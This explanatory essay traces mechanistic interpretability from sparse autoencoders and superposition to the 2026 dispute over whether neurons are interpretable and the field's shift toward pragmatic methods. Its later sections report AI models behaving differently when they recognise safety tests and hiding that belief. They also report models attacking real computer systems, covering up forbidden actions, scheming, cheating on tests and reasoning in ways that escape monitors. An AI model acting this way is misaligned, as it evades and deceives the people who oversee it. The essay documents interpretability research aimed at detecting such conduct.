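The pentagon shows how the sparsity penalty can lead an autoencoder to the right description of a vector, and how it can lead to the wrong one. The dictionary has five directions of length 1, and A and C are the neighbours of B. A vector equal to 1 × B can also be written as 1.618 × A + 1.618 × C. The penalty is 1 for the first description and 3.236 for the second, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the first, which is correct. But if A and C are both present with strength 1, their sum is the same vector as 0.618 × B. The correct description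 then has a penalty of 2 and the wrong one only 0.618, so training pushes toward the wrong one. Such coincidences should be rarer in spaces with thousands of dimensions, but a sparse description is still not guaranteed to be the one the network uses.

Anthropic first reported success with the method in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023), another paper with Olah as corresponding author. The researchers studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to about 131,000 features and focused on one with 4,096, including separate features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and legal language. A rater scored features and neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not guess what it was for.

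Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues independently arrived at the same method as Anthropic. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, appeared about three weeks before Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* and used Pythia, a family of small open models. Anthropic contributed the word "monosemanticity", but both groups developed the technique from older work on sparse coding.

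*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Adly Templeton and colleagues, again including Olah, tested whether the method would work on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers applied it to the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token and that every layer adds to, instead of to neurons. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million items. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when the researchers forced it to a very high value, Claude claimed to be the bridge. The dictionaries were far from complete. About 65% of the items in the largest one never activated on the data the researchers checked, and it had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could name them all.

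*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* returned to vision, using sparse autoencoders to split some polysemantic neurons in that network's early layers into more monosemantic parts. Other labs also built sparse autoencoders, and some were dissatisfied with the results. One serious doubt concerns the interpretability ratings that established the method's reputation. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders, like several other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent social emotion in a dead fish. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence unless researchers also test it against alternatives.

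### The 2026 dispute over neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the people who had presented the original vision examples, challenged them in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he, Olah and much of the field misread the evidence, and that researchers can study neurons directly without untangling them first. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools. Both Goodfire and the companies that would buy such tools have an interest in that conclusion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was especially interested in Cammarata's work.

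Cammarata and Olah found the car circuit in 2019. They took it to show that the network stored the car signal among dog neurons for a later layer to read back out, but Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination". This is a strong objection, because superposition was supposed to save space without losing information. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind. He also rejects the old reading of the cat and car neuron. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting, he thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. *Zoom In* had ruled out "some subtle shared feature". The two readings predict different responses to a plain drawing of a V, so researchers could settle the question with artificial images, as they did for curves.

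More broadly, he thinks flaws in InceptionV1's architecture overloaded its late layers, and weak tools made them look even worse. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where he and his colleagues had once found almost none. Superposition would explain the earlier result by a shortage of neurons, but the new network had no more neurons than the old one. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for specific kinds, but they did not mix unrelated things.

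For language models, he gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, an open model. In many current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts each end, or *pole*, separately. A neuron with unrelated functions at its two ends would therefore count as two poles with one function each. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI classified about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

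Cammarata argues that most of the remaining mixtures come from a neuron branching out as it learns, which he calls *recursive generalization*. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this account, meanings that share a neuron have a common history, and a researcher who knows that history can make sense of them. It is hard to decide which meanings are related, though, because a determined reader can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. Cammarata concedes that his percentages depend on his choice of thresholds and on what counts as "one thing", and he presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

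The essay drew mixed reactions. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that Altman praised it and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". According to the news digest, Chris Potts of Stanford thought it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier, while Neel Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because labeling each neuron is far from understanding how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer together. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still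 unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### What the newer measurements add

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more careful than the essay. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one function or one that far outweighed the others. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which a second model used to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since random text seldom resembles what any particular neuron detects. The descriptions also passed a harder test, in which they were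 used to write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues still accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

A model could use few neurons at a time and still give each of them several meanings, so sparse activity does not imply monosemanticity. Sparsity also seems to depend on how it is measured. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a small forum study, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so tracing a larger model's computation neuron by neuron means examining more neurons. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router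 sorts tokens. The study did not label any neurons, so despite its title it does not test the 90% figure.

Better evidence comes from researchers outside Goodfire. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders, partly because they used the combined output of a layer of neurons instead of the neurons' own activations.

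At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, asked what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, one neuron is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it contributes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a difficulty for superposition among neurons, because a neuron shared by dogs and cars would have to add something for both whenever it fired. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods,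 but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so trained tools remain useful.

All these language results come from open models. As testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, nobody outside the leading labs knows how far the results apply to closed models.

### Superposition in the residual stream

Even if neurons turn out to be mostly clean, superposition may survive elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She gives four reasons:

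- Superposition everywhere would create too much noise, as features interfere with one another.
- The residual stream has much more need of compression than the neurons do.
- Circuitry to correct the resulting errors would probably cost more than it saved.
- When Goodfire used another method to break a model's neuron layers into working parts, it found fewer parts than neurons.

Counting neurons and dimensions supports her second reason. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, about 459,000 in total, and they all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. The toy model fits this picture well because its compressed layer works like a residual stream, not like a layer of neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also took its features from the residual stream, so clean neurons would not make its dictionaries pointless. Linsefors doubts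 that superposition is a very useful concept in practice.

Compression in the residual stream would still be an obstacle to reverse engineering. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even with a perfect list of features, a researcher would find large weights between unrelated features because they share the crowded residual stream. Their note, which Anthropic published two months before Cammarata's essay, still described neurons as polysemantic. Olah appears not to have replied publicly to the essay as of early December 2026.

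## The researchers and institutions that took up the programme

Cammarata published his essay as a long illustrated page on its own website, not in a journal. Olah's programme has spread mostly through writing of this kind, along with free software, recorded talks and mentoring. A fairly small number of people did most of this work, and some of them have since changed their goals.

### Distill and Anthropic's web papers

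Olah and Shan Carter launched Distill in 2017 as a peer-reviewed journal whose articles were interactive web pages. The Circuits thread was an experiment within the journal. A single circuit or small family of neurons seemed too narrow a topic for an ordinary machine learning paper, so the editors invited short articles and planned to intersperse them with critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields. Distill organised the thread through an open Slack channel, where newcomers could propose articles or ask for small projects. Previous authors decided which articles to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements. The editors thought the format might turn out to be great or terrible. The thread's front page eventually listed nine articles and nine participants, but no outside commentary.

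Distill went on hiatus in July 2021. Its volunteer editors were struggling with burnout and had begun to wonder whether authors should publish their own work. Anthropic began doing so that December, when it opened the Transformer Circuits thread. The thread kept Distill's long interactive pages, and some papers include comments and replications by outside researchers. But it has no independent editor, so Anthropic alone decides which of its results to publish.

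The team also posts short notes. In *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023), it shared developing ideas and minor points it was unlikely ever to write a paper about. The team was still publishing the series in October 2026, and asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks "at a lab meeting".

The October 2026 note in *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) shows how ideas spread through these channels. Anthropic had introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. It averages many Jacobians, tables of how much each output number would change if each number at the middle layer changed slightly. A post on the forum LessWrong then improved the lens for early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey built on both. Their version sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each and largely discards the clusters that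 give poor readings. Ayonrinde did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the two released the code with a public demonstration on Neuronpedia.

Olah's interviews reached people who would not have read his research. In 2021 he gave a long interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, to the 80,000 Hours podcast, which had a large audience among people choosing careers in AI safety.

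### Neel Nanda

Nanda is the clearest example of a researcher trained by Olah who went on to train others. He finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, spent a year on AI safety internships and then worked at Anthropic "under Chris Olah", as he puts it in *About Me*. He had left by February 2023, when AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI alignment, introduced him as an independent researcher about to join DeepMind. He therefore worked under Olah for less than two years.

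In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview, Nanda described what attracted him to the field. He remembered "one tiny subfield led by this one dude, Chris Olah" that seemed to be getting real insights while almost nobody worked on it. He thought he could be one of its top researchers within a year.

His best-known independent result is reverse engineering in Olah's original sense. He trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers *a* and *b* modulo *p*, which means wrapping around after *p* as a clock wraps around after 12. The network turned each number into an angle. On a 12-hour clock each step is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network cannot add angles directly, but it can multiply their sines and cosines, and a school identity does the rest:

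cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here w is the angle per step. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. With p = 113, the value in Nanda's experiment, the correct answer scores 1 at any single frequency and the next-best answer scores 0.998, so the network adds the scores from several frequencies to separate them. Nanda told The Inside View that, of all known examples, he was most confident that this one was really there. A tiny network with a single mathematical task is also about as favourable a case as one could design.

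His teaching probably mattered more than his results. He thought *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which he had co-written, was very good but that most people did not understand it, so he recorded himself talking through it for three hours, using a laptop microphone and drawing on the trackpad. The video got about 5,000 views, and several people told him they understood the paper only after watching it. He credits the format to Cammarata, who had filmed himself playing with the interactive figures in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a Distill article by Olah and colleagues.

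Nanda also wrote a glossary for the field, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. He says he wants it to resolve "research debt", a phrase Olah and Carter used in 2017 for the work that poor explanations leave to later readers. The glossary keeps Olah's terms with some corrections. Olah's group had defined features as directions, but Nanda defines a feature more loosely, as a property of the input, and treats directions as a separate hypothesis about how networks represent features. A reader can then reject the hypothesis and still use the word. He calls both "feature" and "circuit" fuzzy, and thinks the boldest form of universality is probably false. He also wrote that single neurons match features fairly well in InceptionV1 but "at best only slightly" in transformers. Readers who learned the subject from the glossary learned this view, which Cammarata now disputes.

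TransformerLens, the software library Nanda built after leaving Anthropic, lets researchers record and change activations inside open language models. According to its documentation, the interface was heavily inspired by Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool built by Elhage and Olah. Researchers outside the company could therefore work much as Olah's team did, but on smaller models.

Nanda mentors mainly through MATS, a full-time research programme that runs twice a year and pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers. He once mentored nine people at the same time. By 2025 he had mentored about 50, seven of whom were working at frontier AI companies, according to 80,000 Hours. Bilal Chughtai, for example, learned the subject from Nanda, who was Olah's student, and from Olah's papers. His MATS project with Nanda became *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the clock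 result to other kinds of arithmetic and found mixed evidence for Olah's third claim. Small networks trained on the same task all used solutions from one family, but differed in which ones they used. Chughtai later became a corresponding author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and co-wrote Google DeepMind's 2025 post on changing course.

Nanda became head of DeepMind's interpretability team "by accident", in his words. He joined as an individual researcher, and the team's lead stepped down a few months later.

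### Catherine Olsson and other colleagues

Olsson was more a colleague of Olah's than a student. She had already worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic. In December 2021 she co-authored *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the internal tool, and *A Mathematical Framework*. The next year she was first author of the paper on induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns. On her public profile she now describes her work at Anthropic as improving Claude's behaviour and building tools to do so.

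The induction heads paper also had an effect outside interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, presents it as a success that the discovery led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer that carries a running summary of the text forward. Nanda was less comfortable when he discussed a similar case with AXRP, because a finding that helps people build more capable models may do more harm than good if nobody knows how to make those models safe. He called this by far his strongest guess for how his own work could turn out to be net negative.

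Cammarata worked with Olah at OpenAI and co-wrote most of the Circuits articles discussed above. Jack Lindsey, who belongs to a later generation at Anthropic, helped lead the 2025 work on attribution graphs and wrote the December 2026 statement of the team's new priorities.

### Adoption by other labs, companies and universities

Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into candidate features, spread quickly among the leading labs. Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. In June, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. That summer Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders that few academic groups could have afforded to train. The collection covers Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models and has over 30 million features in total.

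In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, Harvard, MIT, King's College London and several other institutions. Olah was not an author, and by then people who had never worked with him could set an agenda for the field. ICML hosted workshops on mechanistic interpretability in 2024 and 2026.

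The available counts of researchers are rough, and all come from people close to the field. In 2023, Nanda agreed with an interviewer that the field had five people when he entered it, and estimated that it had since grown to 30 to 50. Two years later Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, wrote that the field had grown from "a handful" of researchers to hundreds. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on the pragmatic branch alone. These figures count different things, but even the lowest implies that the field grew several times over.

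Goodfire, whose investors include Anthropic, commercialised the programme. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with the company several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to work out how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. On 16 November, OpenAI named Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as one of four outside organisations that would evaluate its models and safeguards from within. Because OpenAI had considered buying one of its independent assessors, the assessment programme's rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods have practical importance.

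### Google DeepMind's turn

Not every lab that adopted sparse autoencoders stayed with them. Google DeepMind's team spent most of 2024 on the method, then announced in March 2025 that the work would be a lower priority. In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had also given up full reverse engineering as their main goal.

Their first complaint was about measurement. For months they had tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. They improved the numbers but didn't know what they meant, since some error always remained and nobody could say how much was acceptable. They learned more from testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. They had predicted, for example, that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar kinds of data better than an ordinary one, but it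 mostly did not. Results were similarly poor when they tried to make a model unlearn something. The autoencoders were good at finding things that nobody was looking for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a person or place. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from that time, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders help when researchers need hypotheses, but perform worse than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want.

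This does not directly refute the original programme, because a correct list of features could still produce a poor classifier. But if autoencoders had found the units the model computes with, one would expect those units to be useful for more than browsing.

The DeepMind team's favourite example came from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, apparently because it had learned to recognise tests. Lindsey's team took the model's activations on a prompt that suggested a test and subtracted its activations on one that did not. This gave them a *steering vector*, a direction that roughly stands for "this is a test". When they removed it from the model's activations during the evaluation, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The method required one pair of prompts and very little understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The DeepMind researchers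 admit that it is hard to show that such an intervention suppresses awareness of the test rather than simply disturbing the model in some other way. This is a question about mechanism, so settling it may require the older kind of research.

They gave other reasons for the change:

- Current models behave in ways worth studying directly, including scheming and cheating on tests.
- The reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders shows no sign of disappearing.
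- Models often compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes the results of such experiments hard to read.
- Much important behaviour now happens over long chains of reasoning and tool use, far from the single predictions that circuits usually explain.

The team recommends replacing reverse engineering with work on a *proxy task*, a problem with a measurable answer that stands in for a problem expected in future models. In one such task, some researchers secretly train a goal into a model and others try to discover it. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first and limiting open-ended exploration to about two weeks unless it produces something testable. It still uses its tools for working with activations and still checks hypotheses by experiment, but it accepts that much of this work is no longer mechanistic interpretability.

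Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he has become "a big convert to probes". Language researchers had complained about the reinvention of these classifiers.

### Anthropic's new priorities

In *Interpretability Dreams* (May 2023), Olah explained that Anthropic's interpretability team was concentrating on superposition to lay a foundation for everything else the field hoped to do. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused on giving a full account of a network's mechanisms, but over the past year had moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

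Lindsey admits that a complete account has proved difficult, but writes more about the new demand for interpretability. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Reading what the model writes is becoming a less reliable way to find out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

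*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one replacement for the old tools, a method that translates activations into text. It starts with two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with English sentences in place of a list of features. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

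The training requires only that the second copy can use the sentences, not that they are true, so the researchers checked their case studies by other methods. Even a true description covers only what a model represents at one point, not how it got there, which is what a circuit describes. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, although they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

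The team has kept some basic research on how models think and how the effects of training generalise. It still studies representations inside the network and tests its interpretations by intervention, but it no longer prioritises trying to explain the whole network piece by piece.

### The case for continuing

Days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI argued for the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which presents his own views and not company policy. He compares quick methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, but the programmer's overall picture can still be badly wrong, and opening a proper debugger often shows that several assumptions were false at once. He also argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning in a very different future model, while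 a researcher who knows why it works has some idea of what would break it.

Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a neuron's activations with the values that a written explanation predicts, and see whether the model still performs well. They can test circuits in a similar way, by scrambling everything that supposedly does not matter. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Gao takes this as a sign that there is plenty of progress to measure, though it equally shows how far away the goal is.

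As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's results with work on GPT-2 from 2022. Researchers then explained how the model predicts that Mary receives the milk when a sentence says that John and Mary go shopping and John hands some milk over. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the model's neurons unexplained. OpenAI's sparse models use about half a dozen channels and neurons for tasks that Gao considers roughly as complex. But his team trained those models to be simple, whereas the 2022 group had to work with GPT-2 as it was. Gao next hopes for a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

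A commenter on the post questioned whether the goal makes sense, because a model contains far more detail than one person can hold in mind. Even to be confident in the answer to a single question, the commenter argued, a researcher has to assume that no hidden structure elsewhere overturns it. The commenter also asked how ambitious researchers differ from pragmatic ones if they settle for good approximate arguments, but still wanted the work to continue because it seemed more likely to apply to future systems.

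Another reply gave what may be the best practical argument for it. Once a lab uses a probe or a monitor to decide which models to keep, it favours models whose bad behaviour the tool misses, so the signal becomes less trustworthy the more the lab relies on it. A researcher who understands what causes the behaviour could try to correct the cause. It is uncertain whether anyone can reach that understanding in time, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows for the attempt as "one bet among several". Goodfire is betting on it too, and Cammarata expects AI agents to run the experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale his group at OpenAI could not have managed.
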